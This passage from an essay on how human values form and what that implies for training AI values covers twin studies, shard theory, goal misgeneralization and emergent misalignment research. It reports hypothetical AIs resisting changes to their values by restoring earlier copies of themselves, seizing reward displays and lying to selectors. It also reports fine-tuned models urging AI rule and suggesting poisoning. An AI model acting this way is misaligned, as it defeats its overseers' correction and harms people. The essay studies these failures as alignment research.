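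h² = (1 − 0.5ⁿ)² / [(1 − 0.5ⁿ)² + (0.5ⁿ)²]

Heritability in the model is 0% before the first visit, 50% after one, 90% after two and 98% after three. These percentages are much too high for real children because the model leaves out luck, but as in the Swedish data, heritability rises and the family's influence fades. Genes in this model only set the size of one crude reward.

Miller was unconvinced by arguments about what genes can't specify. He argued that biologists find it just as hard to say how genes build a hand, and that animals keep evolving to respond to whatever matters for their survival. Turner replied with a hypothetical example in which adult frogs learn that a certain undercurrent is dangerous, although their senses can't directly detect any sign of it. Evolution might fail to give frogs an aversion to the undercurrent, and biologists would never notice, because they study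 the aversions frogs do have.

Miller is right that people differ genetically in ways that affect their values, so a version of shard theory that gave everyone identical rewards would be false. He is also right that theories of value formation should explain why ordinary differences in upbringing seem to matter so little. But the model shows that heritability doesn't refute the claim that genes work through crude rewards. Miller himself wrote that behaviour genetics explains variation between people, not how traits develop, and shard theory is about how they develop. Turner's example shows that a heritable trait need not be written into the genome, but some values still might be. The experiment in which monkeys learned to fear snakes but not flowers is better evidence for Miller's side than any twin correlation, because it tested the learning process itself.

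### Why a shared trait can have no heritability

Heritability is a ratio:

h² = V_G / V_P

where V_P is the variance of a trait, a measure of how much people differ in it, and V_G is the part that goes with genetic differences. Nearly everyone is born with five fingers on each hand because genes direct their growth. Among adults, most of the differences in the number of fingers come from accidents with saws and machinery. V_G is therefore tiny compared with V_P, and heritability is close to zero, although without the right genes nobody would have fingers at all.

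The same holds for values. If all babies had identical genes for liking sweetness, the liking would be innate, but its heritability would be zero. Fall and colleagues point out that strong natural selection tends to leave everyone with the same variant, which lowers heritability, so their result on dog ownership isn't firm evidence that evolution favoured people who kept dogs. The result also doesn't bear on Turner's claim that children who grow up with a dog reliably come to love it, because that claim is about what most people have in common, and twin studies measure how people differ.

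High heritability doesn't make a trait hard to change, either. Twin studies usually put the heritability of height at around 80%, yet an international team reported in 2016 that South Korean women born in 1996 were about 20 centimetres taller than those born a century earlier. Better food and health care made almost everyone taller, but the differences between people at any one time could still be mostly genetic. One commenter told Miller that culture works similarly, because twin studies nearly always compare people within a single culture. A twin study of attitudes to eating dog meat in South Korea might have given the same heritability in 2000 and 2024, even though public opinion had turned against it.

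### What people in different countries say they value

Surveys of whole populations are better suited to finding what people share. The most widely used follow the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguished ten basic values: benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition. Benevolence means care for people one is often in contact with, and universalism means concern for everyone and for nature. The Australian and German twins filled in a version in which they read a description of a person, such as someone who likes to be in charge and tell others what to do, and answered the question "How much like you is this person?"

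According to *Values, motivation, and physical activity among Chinese sport sciences students*, studies in more than 100 countries have confirmed Schwartz's model. They mainly confirm which values go together and which conflict. In both Finland and Japan, for example, people who prize security tend to care less about excitement. This pattern doesn't show which values people put first.

Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared value rankings in 2001, using broadly representative samples from 13 countries, teachers from 56 and students from 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83% of the samples, the order correlated at 0.80 or more with the average order across countries. This is strong agreement, since unrelated rankings would correlate at about zero, but it allows for differences. Swapping the first and fifth values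 on a list of ten, for example, still gives a rank correlation of 0.81 with the original.

Families rank values in much the same order. In Kandler and colleagues' study of German families, mothers and fathers both rated benevolence highest and power lowest, on average. Their children also rated power lowest, but they rated having fun about as highly as benevolence.

The usual objection is that psychologists rely too heavily on people from rich Western societies. In 2010 Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan cited a count in which 96% of the participants in leading psychology journals came from countries with 12% of the world's population. The objection applies fully to the twin studies of values described here, which come from countries such as Australia, Germany and the United States, but less to Schwartz's surveys, which cover many poorer countries. Still, the teachers and students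 in those surveys have spent years in school and often live in cities, so they may differ less from country to country than the general population does. Schwartz's first questionnaire, which asked about abstract ideals, also worked less well in parts of Africa and in some rural areas, which was one reason for the version with descriptions of people.

Even if the ranking of values is the same everywhere, that doesn't show that genes produce it. Schwartz and Bardi explained the ranking partly by every society's need for cooperation. Groups fall apart without it, so parents and teachers everywhere have reason to praise helpfulness and discourage the pursuit of power. In the notation V = f(G, E), a value can be reliable because people's environments (E) are alike in some respect, as well as because their genomes (G) are.

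The categories are also very broad. Two people can both rank benevolence first and disagree about whom to help, and what people say they value may differ from what they choose. A Hutu farmer in 1994 who hid a Tutsi friend and joined in killing other Tutsi could have sincerely said that helping the people around him was very important to him.

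## What the human case implies for instilling values in AI

Every person in the studies of food, family and dogs had a human genome and a human childhood. In July and August 2022 Turner and Pope argued that AI developers should learn from such lives anyway. Their reasoning comes to this:

1. People come to value real things, such as relatives and dogs, by learning during their lives.
2. Training an AI system resembles that learning more than it resembles evolution.
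3. So someone who understood how human learning produces values could choose what an AI system will value.

The argument uses "predictable" in different senses. For people to learn to value dogs, value formation only has to be reliable. If training resembles human learning, a forecaster could apply what psychologists know about people to an AI with no track record, which would help make its values forecastable. Choosing those values requires value formation to be steerable, which doesn't follow from the two premises alone.

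Turner started from the fact that some people care about diamonds, so researchers have a working example to study. He contrasted this with research on idealised programs with unlimited computing power, which has no working example. He wanted to understand how people come to care about things well enough to build an AI that makes diamonds, then adjust the training to get one that presses green buttons instead. He wasn't arguing that AI will turn out well because people often do.

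One reader compared this to saying that nuclear forces hold energy, which is true but doesn't explain how to extract it. Another doubted that anybody values diamonds for their chemistry, since marketing made them a symbol of wealth. A woman who learns that her diamond is glass will usually be upset, so she values something besides its appearance. But she may care about its price or the honesty of the man who gave it to her, and neither would help an engineer who wants an AI to value crystals of carbon.

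Pope defended the approach with an analogy to birds. No bird can lift a ton, but the aerodynamics of bird flight also work for aircraft that can. Similarly, the limits of human kindness don't prove that the mechanism behind it would fail in a more powerful mind. A commenter added some history that complicates the comparison. Wilbur Wright saw that birds roll by changing the angle of their wingtips, so he knew the manoeuvre was possible, but he still had to invent a way for a machine to do it. He found one while idly twisting a cardboard box.

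### Human learning or evolution

Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, defends the claim that training resembles human learning. In the notation used earlier, selection affects a person's values V only through the genome G. Once someone knows G and the environment E, the history of selection adds nothing to a forecast of V:

P(V | G, E, selection) = P(V | G, E)

Gradient descent directly adjusts the numbers that produce an AI system's behaviour, much as learning adjusts the connections in a brain, whereas natural selection can only adjust genes. Brains and large networks also have far more adjustable parts than a genome, a difference that Pope thinks strongly affects how a system learns.

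In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each change that selection makes to the genes, assuming two updates a second and a 20-year generation. Developers, unlike selection, can correct an AI system throughout its training. Pope compares evolution to a car company whose cars explode because it fitted landmines as hubcaps, a mistake that other companies can easily avoid. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that the mistake may be harder to avoid, because AI systems that help build their successors would be doing much what people do when they teach their children. Pope himself credits such teaching with the rapid growth of human abilities.

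Pope's equation is right for a person whose genome already exists. But AI developers have to choose the equivalent of G, an architecture and a reward function, whereas natural selection produced the human genome. One critic told Pope that the search for a good reward function would look much more like evolution than like a childhood. Pope answered that developers don't have to search blindly, because they have two options that evolution lacked. They can train a model to predict human judgments and use its predictions as the reward, or start from a language model that has already learned from human writing. However, an AI system built this way would have rewards very unlike a child's, which makes childhood a poorer guide to what it will value.

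Another commenter imagined a snake with human intelligence that grows up among people and takes chemistry classes with them. Pope agreed that the snake would probably learn to value very different things from its classmates, because it would lack their reward circuits. The same applies to an AI system unless its developers give it something that serves the same function as those circuits.

The snake came up because the commenter had read a 4% figure in Pope's essay as the share of human values that comes from genes. The figure was Pope's rough estimate of how much weight evidence from evolution should get in forecasts of what an AI will value. He gave 60% to human learning and 36% to everything else, including economics, politics, microbial ecology and machine-learning results. Pope called the estimate "not very deeply considered", and he later added that he had shifted a lot of weight to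 machine-learning results after learning more about deep learning.

The billions of human childhoods, which Pope also cites, are not billions of independent tests. Suppose someone wants to know how often learning systems of every kind come to care about their companions, and uses n people as the sample. If people's outcomes correlate at ρ because they share nearly the same reward circuits, the sample is worth only

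n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With 8 billion people and an invented ρ of 0.1, that is about 10. The billions still tell us a great deal about human beings, so they are excellent evidence of reliability. They are weaker evidence about minds with other rewards.

Pope accepts that humans cover only a small region of possible minds, but thinks the record of human evolution covers an even smaller one. Two commenters disagreed. Oliver Sourbut suggested counting the evolution of animal values in general, not just human values. The other argued that evolution shows what happens when one mind is far more capable than another, because it produced everything from ants to humans, while people differ little in ability.

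### Why people don't pursue genetic fitness

The rival analogy starts from the gap between what natural selection favoured and what people want. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between two invented characters, one argues that people would abandon DNA without regret if they could move their minds into computers, and expects the first AGI to be just as indifferent to its training objective. The other, Simplicia, objects that this reasoning rules out "We train for X and get X" in advance, although people have often trained deep learning systems successfully.

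Pope replies that evolution never had a chance to make people value inclusive genetic fitness, because no ancestral human had the concept. A standard formula from evolutionary biology shows why this matters. Let z be how strongly a person values fitness and w the number of surviving offspring. If children inherit z from their parents unchanged, selection changes its average from one generation to the next by

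Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where w̄ is the average number of offspring. If z is zero for everybody, it can't vary with w, so the covariance is zero and so is the change. Turner gave Pope the matching argument about learning, which is shard theory's point that a missing concept can't receive credit for a reward.

This explains why nobody valued fitness as such, but not why people fail to value something close to it, such as having as many surviving children as possible. Ancestral people knew what children were and presumably differed in how much they wanted them. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* dates the oldest condom-like devices to at least 5,000 years ago and notes that many premodern peoples knew of herbal contraceptives. So people have long been able to have sex without having children, and a stronger wish for children could have spread.

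Evolution did, to some extent, give people a wish for descendants. Sourbut noted that many people care about lineage and descendants, and doubted that Pope's account fully explains this. But the wish is modest. In most rich countries, women now have too few children to keep the population steady. A likely reason is that for most of human history, sexual desire and affection for the resulting babies were enough to lead people to have and raise children, so an explicit wish for many children added little. The same could happen in training. If a simple goal earns as much reward as the intended one in every training case, training does little to favor the intended goal, even if the system has the concept of it.

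*Evolution Solved Alignment* counts humans as a success by evolution's measure because our population has grown so fast. That is true so far, but people could multiply without caring whether they did, and we can't predict from that growth what they will do with the next technology.

In his 2023 essay, Pope also rejects the idea that evolution trained humans in one environment and then deployed them in another. A woman who takes the pill today grew up in the modern world, and her brain has been learning from it since birth. She and her distant ancestors are separate training runs of a similar system. This correction is fair, but developers still face a related problem. Suppose a reward function gives good results in one model, and a company then uses it to train a larger model on different data. The reward function would be like the human genome, which "worked" in one environment and then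 produced people with different priorities in another.

### Hindsight, luck and borrowed instincts

Joachim Bartosik, one of Pope's readers, objected that human values are whatever humans learned, so it's no achievement that humans learned them. Similarly, children's love for dogs looks like a success for the learning process partly because we already know the outcome, though nobody specified dogs as the target beforehand.

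The AI researcher Nora Belrose answered that there was a target of sorts, namely what helped ancestral humans pass on their genes, such as cooperation, sex, avoiding death, and sweet or fatty food. People do value these things. Elsewhere she imagined an anthropologist 100,000 years ago who notices empathy, parental care and revenge, and correctly predicts that they will last. But the anthropologist is extrapolating from people they have already observed, which wouldn't help them predict the values of a new kind of mind.

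Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about philosophical problems in AI, drew a gloomier lesson from Belrose's list. Perhaps evolution settled for food and sex because fitness itself was too hard a target. It also had millions or billions of training runs, and a failure in one of them was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. If a fraction q of reward designs lead to good values, the chance of finding at least one in k blind attempts is

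1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose, for illustration, that each independent attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then about 0.5% in five attempts and about 99% in five thousand.

Belrose replied that people get frequent feedback about food, love and revenge, so a mind can easily learn to value them. She would expect evolution to take the easy route, and took this as a sign that alignment is easy. That follows only if what developers want an AI to value is equally easy to learn. Pope has a better answer to the calculation. He points out that developers can adjust a system's internal settings directly instead of making blind attempts, and argues that this gives them more control even if they don't understand how the system works. Developers can also practise on small models. Both points support steerability, provided that controlling a system's behaviour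 in training also controls its values, and that large models resemble small ones.

A further objection is that affection for dogs depends on compassion that evolution had already built into human rewards. Pope replied that reward circuits can't contain compassion and can only reward actions that compassion probably caused, but that this crude method works. He thought that slightly stronger rewards from dogs would produce someone who likes dogs slightly more, not someone who wants to fill the universe with tiny dog faces. He cited people born blind as evidence that value formation doesn't depend on precise settings. They miss every reward that comes through sight but still have ordinary human values.

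Blindness is a good test of losing one social signal, but a blind baby still has touch, voices and play, which seem able to replace the sight of faces. The Romanian children who grew up without steady carers lost more of what normally attaches children to people, and fewer of them formed secure attachments. An AI system would start with none of these social rewards. So the evidence suggests that human values survive the loss of one signal among several, but it doesn't show what values would develop without any of them.

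### Abstract values

People can see and touch dogs, but they also value more abstract things. Wei Dai pointed out that many people, himself included, value doing what is right and thinking well about philosophy, though even professional philosophers disagree about what these involve. He asked how anyone could ensure that an AI learned to value the right version. He also gave the example of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who cares about the enormous number of future lives that might be lost if humanity is slow to settle space. Children can't be rewarded for how well the distant future goes, because it hasn't happened yet.

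Belrose answered that such concerns come from culture. People took thousands of years to develop the idea of a long future that they could influence, so it didn't exist in time for evolution to use it, but developers can use it now by training AI systems to imitate the human thinking that leads to long-term concern. This is a good explanation of where Bostrom's concern came from, but it only partly answers Wei Dai. A system that imitates philosophers will also imitate their disagreements, and someone has to decide which philosophers it should follow when it acts.

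Human moral views may not be a good target either. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad consider arguments that people's moral beliefs lose support if evolution would have produced them whether or not they were true. They think such arguments make it harder even to define the alignment problem. They favour a "parliamentary" approach, which broadly means giving rival moral views a say rather than choosing one.

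Developers may be able to aim for something more modest than human-like values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that an AI's motives can differ from ours as long as they produce safe behaviour in the situations it actually meets that give it a chance to go rogue. Developers could pursue this target without reproducing a human childhood or resolving many of the philosophical questions about values. They would still need to forecast the system's behaviour in situations too dangerous to try out.

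### Training an AI to value diamonds

Turner tried to show that developers could steer an AI towards a chosen object with ordinary methods. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), he describes how they might train one to value diamonds. The AI in his story kills everyone, but he accepts this because the exercise is only about whether it ends up making lots of diamonds. He made up many of the details and didn't think AGI was likely to arrive this way.

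Developers first train a large network to predict images, text and other data, so that it learns the concept of a diamond before it receives any reward. It then learns to move by imitating people in a simulation, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Next, the developers have the network control a robot and reward it for approaching diamonds. The tasks get harder, from crossing a room to winning at chess and solving mazes, but each one ends with a diamond.

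The AI might learn to value shiny things instead of diamonds. To prevent this, the developers also show it sapphires, chairs and shiny white objects that aren't diamonds, and penalise it for approaching them. The scheme from the toddler's visits to the dog, in which each feature has its own value, shows how this could work. Suppose a diamond has the features "diamond" and "shiny", while a piece of glass has only the feature "shiny". Both values start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.5.

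| Object | Reward | Error | Value of "diamond" afterwards | Value of "shiny" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Glass | −1 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Diamond | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| Glass | −1 | −1.125 | 0.875 | −0.438 |

With more trials, "diamond" approaches 2 and "shiny" approaches −1, so the AI seeks diamonds and avoids glass. But the method separates only the features that the developers think to separate. Moissanite, a different mineral, looks much like diamond. If it never appears in training, "diamond" and "stone that sparkles like a diamond" receive the same credit. Turner suggests looking inside the network to see which features a diamond activates, then designing cases in which only the right feature predicts the reward.

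The developers also offer the AI a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five. They penalise it for taking the certain diamonds and reward it for taking the gamble. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so this training favours any tendency that leads the AI to pursue more diamonds.

Eventually the AI understands its own training. If it mainly wants diamonds, it can see that a change in its values would lead to fewer of them, so it guards against such changes, for instance by restoring an earlier copy of itself. By then it also has tendencies to seek power, play games, earn reward and win human approval. These tendencies settle into a stable set of goals in which diamonds dominate, a process Turner calls a values handshake.

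Turner lists several open questions, including whether shard theory applies to such a system at all. He also asks what "near a diamond" would mean to an AI that thinks it is a robot and then discovers it is running on a server farm.

### Soares's criticism

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, replied within days. He thought that training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot that steers towards diamonds. Harder tasks would make it think, but would also reward goals such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the part that responded to diamonds might value glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near a diamond rather than the diamond's existence.

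Turner answered that chess and mazes already require thought, and that reinforcement learning might combine skills copied from people into something better than any of those people had. He agreed that the AI would acquire other goals, but asked why Soares expected them to replace the interest in diamonds rather than exist alongside it. He agreed that the interest might not form properly and called this one of the main ways the plan could fail, though he thought fairly simple measures might fix it.

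How much an AI's other goals matter depends on the goal we are trying to instill. An AI that devotes 60% of its resources to diamonds and 40% to puzzles still makes an enormous number of diamonds. Turner says the counterpart for human values would be an AI that really helps people while also pursuing other goals. But people need food, land and air, and an AI that devoted 40% of its effort to something else could destroy these in the process. Partial success with diamonds is therefore less encouraging for human welfare than it looks.

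Soares also said that Turner had changed the problem. MIRI had asked for an AI that definitely maximises diamonds because researchers who solved this would learn how to aim minds in general. Turner said he had never claimed to have a maximiser, and considered maximising one simple quantity extremely hard and the wrong thing to study. He compared his proposal to the advice that deep learning can solve problems in computer vision, which is useful even though the person giving it can't say how the finished network will recognise a cat.

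The comparison with vision is a fair defence of steering without full understanding. The breeder who raised a daughter to love pedigrees also steered her without fully understanding how. But anyone can test a vision system by showing it new pictures, while developers can't safely give an AI control of the world to see what it would do.

In January 2023 another critic complained that the plan leaves many choices open, such as how quickly to make the tasks harder, without saying how developers could be confident in those choices beforehand. Turner replied that value formation might be so robust that the obvious choices work, even if nobody can know that yet. In that case the AI could reliably turn out well, but developers still couldn't predict this when deciding whether to start the training run.

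### Values in a more capable mind

Pope expects learned values to survive a large gain in power. He thinks that someone who loves dogs would be very unlikely to eliminate them if they gained great influence over the future. He accepts that this depends on the person, and that many people would damage themselves by making reckless changes to their own minds. The breeding of flat-faced dogs suggests that people can keep loving dogs while making choices that cause them to suffer.

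A commenter on Turner's July essay described an AI chief executive that is rewarded when a share-price display goes up. While the AI is weak, it raises the displayed price by making the company more valuable. Once it is powerful, it seizes the display. The reward is the same throughout, but it depended on the company's success only because the AI was weak.

Pope responds to cases like this by arguing that people don't usually pursue reward itself. Few would press a button that gave them endless pleasure but killed someone they loved. This is good evidence that a learning process can produce values that compete with reward. Whether the chief executive has such values depends on what its training reinforced. It might care about the company's customers if thoughts about them regularly led to reward, and the same is true of the display.

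Soares worried most about what happens when a mind examines itself and tries to resolve its conflicts. Many people couldn't bring themselves to kill thousands of people one by one, yet someone can drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, a person might decide to care just as much about victims they can't see, or decide that caring about the ones they can see was a weakness. He also gave the example of someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. That person may not side with the stronger feeling after thinking it over.

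Turner replied that an AI that mostly cares about diamonds would reject any new goals that led to fewer diamonds. He granted that a tendency could be lost if it was inactive while the AI reflected, or if stronger tendencies opposed it. One commenter thought this favoured the tendencies most involved in reflection, such as seeking knowledge or power. An interest in diamonds might then be more like an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, which few people would defend as one of their deepest values. Another commenter suggested training the AI while it reflects and rewarding it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. This might work, but an AI that understood what its trainers were looking for could learn to state that conclusion without believing it.

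The human evidence on how values change as abilities grow is mixed. In a later exchange about Soares's criticism, one participant noted that people with more education and income tend to have fewer children and spend the time and money on other things they enjoy. Another pointed out that plenty of people still want children for their own sake. This suggests that a value can persist in a more capable population even as people spend a smaller share of their time and money on it. But no human's intelligence has multiplied many times over, so we can't use the human case to predict the values of a mind whose intelligence has.

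### Ten bits of selection

Pope and Turner see an encouraging sign in the fact that some people are much more caring than others. If someone picks the most caring person out of 1,024, the choice conveys

log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits

of information. They take this to mean that a small amount of pressure on the genes and experiences behind caring could greatly increase it. Turner contrasts this with flying, at which no human is any better than another. If it were truly hard to make a mind more caring, he argues, people would differ much less in how caring they are.

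The variation shows that caring depends on something in people's genes, surroundings or luck. But ten bits are enough only to pick out one of 1,024 existing people, and don't specify how to make another person like them. If caring follows a bell curve, the most caring of 1,024 people would on average be about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean. If half of the variance comes from genes and experiences that someone could reproduce, and half from luck, a new person with the same genes and experiences would be expected to score only about 0.5 × 3.25 ≈ 1.6 standard deviations above the mean.

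Selection also requires a way to measure caring. Among 1,024 people, the top scorer on a test would on average score about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean. If the test correlates with real caring at 0.3, that person would on average be only about 1 standard deviation above the mean in real caring (0.3 × 3.25). The problem could be worse for AI. A commenter on Soares's criticism proposed training a million AI systems with different rewards and learning from the ones that came closest to valuing diamonds, but admitted that the best performers might just be better liars.

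Extra selection brings smaller and smaller gains. If men's height has a mean of 175 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7, the tallest of 1,024 men would be about 198 centimetres tall. The tallest of about a million, which is twenty bits of selection, would be only about 209. If caring works similarly, selection alone would find very kind people, but not someone whose kindness is far outside the human range.

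One of Turner's readers asked what would happen if the choice were among all possible minds rather than people. The minds would vary far more, but almost none would care about anyone, so picking the best of 1,024 would achieve nothing. The ten bits used to select among people come on top of the information needed to specify a human being. Nobody knows how much of the information in the genome matters for caring about others.

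By the same calculation, the least caring person in 1,024 is also ten bits away. The variation is therefore evidence that caring is sensitive to its causes. Steering requires this sensitivity, but it also means that a small mistake could do harm. To steer caring, researchers would have to find out which causes matter and how to change them.

### Designing the reward function

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes says that the overwhelming majority of work on reinforcement learning is about how a system learns from rewards, and very little is about which rewards to give it. Similarly, he says that the neuroscience AI researchers draw on concentrates on the parts of the brain that learn, and that hardly anyone in that field studies the steering part, which supplies the rewards. He wants researchers to find out what kind of reward function, if any, would produce an AGI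 that cares about human welfare for its own sake rather than one that behaves like a callous sociopath.

Byrnes's companion post, *Reward Function Design*, treats human social instincts as an apparent proof that such reward functions exist, since most people learn from their innate rewards without becoming ruthless seekers of power. His inference is more cautious than Pope's because he doesn't assume that an AI would develop similar values from whatever rewards developers find convenient. He is also concerned about current methods, and in July 2026 he published a set of questions and answers titled "RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI".

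When a reader asked how the proposal relates to existing research, Byrnes said the field should have room for many ideas, including rewards for curiosity, extra rewards for progress towards a goal, and methods for an AI to infer people's wants from their behaviour.

To apply the toy formula for sympathy, a programmer would need to write detectors that train an AI to signal when it is thinking about a person, without knowing where that concept will form. If the detectors responded to fluent speech, for example, the AI might sympathise with other chatbots as much as with people. Commenters also raised the possibility of an AI that feels compassion for other AI systems and is indifferent to humans. The programmer would also need to give the friendliness term the correct sign, since the wrong one would produce spite.

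Byrnes distinguishes designing a reward function from deciding what an AI's motives should be. People can describe motives in ordinary language, but a reward function has to be a working program. *Reward Function Design* acknowledges in the discussion below it that even if the program captured the intended motive perfectly, the AI could still learn a different goal from the rewards. For example, if people always thanked the AI when it made their lives better, it might come to value the thanks.

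## How well training predicts an AI's values

An AI that valued people's thanks instead of their welfare would seem to work well as long as the two went together. Researchers have reproduced this problem in small systems by training a system while two possible goals always coincide, then separating the goals to see which one it pursues.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. The agent received a reward only for reaching the coin. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the right end of the level.

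Its score alone might have hidden this. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent that showed how often an agent picks up the coin in passing. The trained agent may only have been better at staying alive, but without the baseline, its score would look like a moderate liking for coins.

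Behaviour is partial evidence of values because different values can produce the same behaviour. Bayes' rule shows how far some observed behaviour D should shift the odds between two explanations:

P(coin | D) / P(right | D) = [P(D | coin) / P(D | right)] × [P(coin) / P(right)]

Here "coin" means the agent pursues coins, and "right" means it just heads right. When the coin is always at the right-hand end, both explanations predict the same behaviour, so the first bracket equals 1 and even a million successful levels leave the odds unchanged. A level with the coin elsewhere is much more informative. Suppose an agent that pursues coins would get 95% of them in such levels, and one that heads right would get 55.5%. A single miss then multiplies the odds in favour of "coin" by 0.05/0.445, or about 0.11.

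Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for this kind of failure. Training has to be varied enough to teach real skill, and some other goal has to be correlated with the reward during training but not afterwards. A developer can check for both in advance, but can't tell from them which goal the agent will learn. In another test, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The agent preferred colour to shape fairly reliably, but a forecaster would have had no reason to expect that from the reward.

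The coin agent's goal was easy to steer once researchers knew what had gone wrong. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, however, the agent kept relying on location until training varied the reward's position over quite a large area. Evan Hubinger had proposed that maze test in 2020, so researchers had foreseen the general problem before anyone demonstrated it.

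### Insecure code

Language models have produced bigger surprises. During pretraining, a model learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Developers can then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller dataset.

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But it also said that AIs should rule the world, and it advised a user who was tired of her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost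 never did.

The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Betley described it as a "totally accidental finding", and outsiders hadn't expected it either. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, who later studied the effect, wrote that a survey of experts before publication had shown it to be highly unexpected. (Edward Turner is not the Alex Turner of shard theory.)

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises two controls from the original study. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the dataset presented as educational. The flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The model's training seems to have been sensitive to the difference between a programmer slipping a flaw into a customer's software, which is bad behaviour, and a teacher showing the same flaw to a class.

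In June 2025 researchers at OpenAI proposed a similar explanation, that a model learns to imitate many personalities, or personas, during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens an immoral one. They found that further fine-tuning could reverse the damage. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that both the damage and the recovery depended heavily on superficial features of the data. The apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length.

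### How reliable the effect is

Other narrow datasets have a similar effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three versions of a model, each fine-tuned on a different kind of data. On unrelated prompts, the medical version gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial version 34.5% and the sports version 27.3%. Overall rates like these can be misleading, because models with the same rate can misbehave in different ways (*Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

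The effect is much less regular across models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 models with public weights. They compared a version of each model trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, to separate emergent misalignment from the general harm that any fine-tuning can do. In one test, the models completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model wrote that it would end the friendship when trained on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun when trained on insecure code.

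GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both of two training runs. Three others showed it in only one run. Their two runs differed only in the random seed, which sets things like the order of the examples, so chance alone changed the result. Both models that showed the effect consistently had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models tended to be more susceptible (r = 0.67). This makes it harder to learn about large models by experimenting on small ones.

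The misalignment usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven runs with the effect, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. In the other two, stopping early would have lost somewhat more performance. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore call the effect avoidable, which is true for a developer who knows what to test for and checks the model repeatedly during training. Early stopping would have been much less useful in 2024, when nobody was looking for talk of enslaving humanity in a model trained to write code.

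### Forecasts made before training

In mid-2025 Runjin Chen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues tried to use the idea of personas to make forecasts. They prompted a model to be evil, then to be the opposite, and measured the average difference in its internal activity. They called this difference, which is a direction in the network's activity, a persona vector. They also found vectors for flattery and making up facts.

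To estimate how a dataset will change a model, they compared the dataset's answers with the answers the model would have given anyway:

ΔP = average of [a(x, y) − a(x, y₀)] · v

Here x is a prompt, y is the dataset's answer, y₀ is the model's own answer, a is the network's internal activity, and v is the persona vector, scaled to length 1. If the dataset's answers average 3 along the flattery vector and the model's own answers average 1, then ΔP is 2, and training on the dataset should make the model more prone to flattery. In experiments on two fairly small models, datasets with a higher ΔP produced more of the trait.

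A developer can calculate ΔP without training the model, so it is a real forecast. But it covers only traits that someone has thought to measure. Developers worried about buggy code in 2024 would have had little reason to calculate a coding dataset's evil score.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation and offer a different predictor, the distance between a prompt and the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal activity. Of 822 test prompts, those closer to the data drew more evil answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and evil answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no such pattern when they instead prompted a model to play an evil persona.

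That correlation overstates how well anyone could have forecast a particular answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer of the network that gave the best result. But their account did lead to a successful new test. It suggested that the format of the data matters, because advice is closer than code to the questions people usually ask. When they rewrote advice as code while keeping the content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% across all the models and datasets they tried.

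Other researchers have tried to forecast which things a model will favour. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, used datasets that shift a model's preferences even though nothing in them appears to mention the thing it comes to prefer. They averaged the original model's internal activity on the dataset, added a multiple of this average to its activity as it answered questions such as "What is your favourite animal?", and took the answers as their forecast. These are the results for one model:

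| Favourite | Named before training | Forecast | Named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
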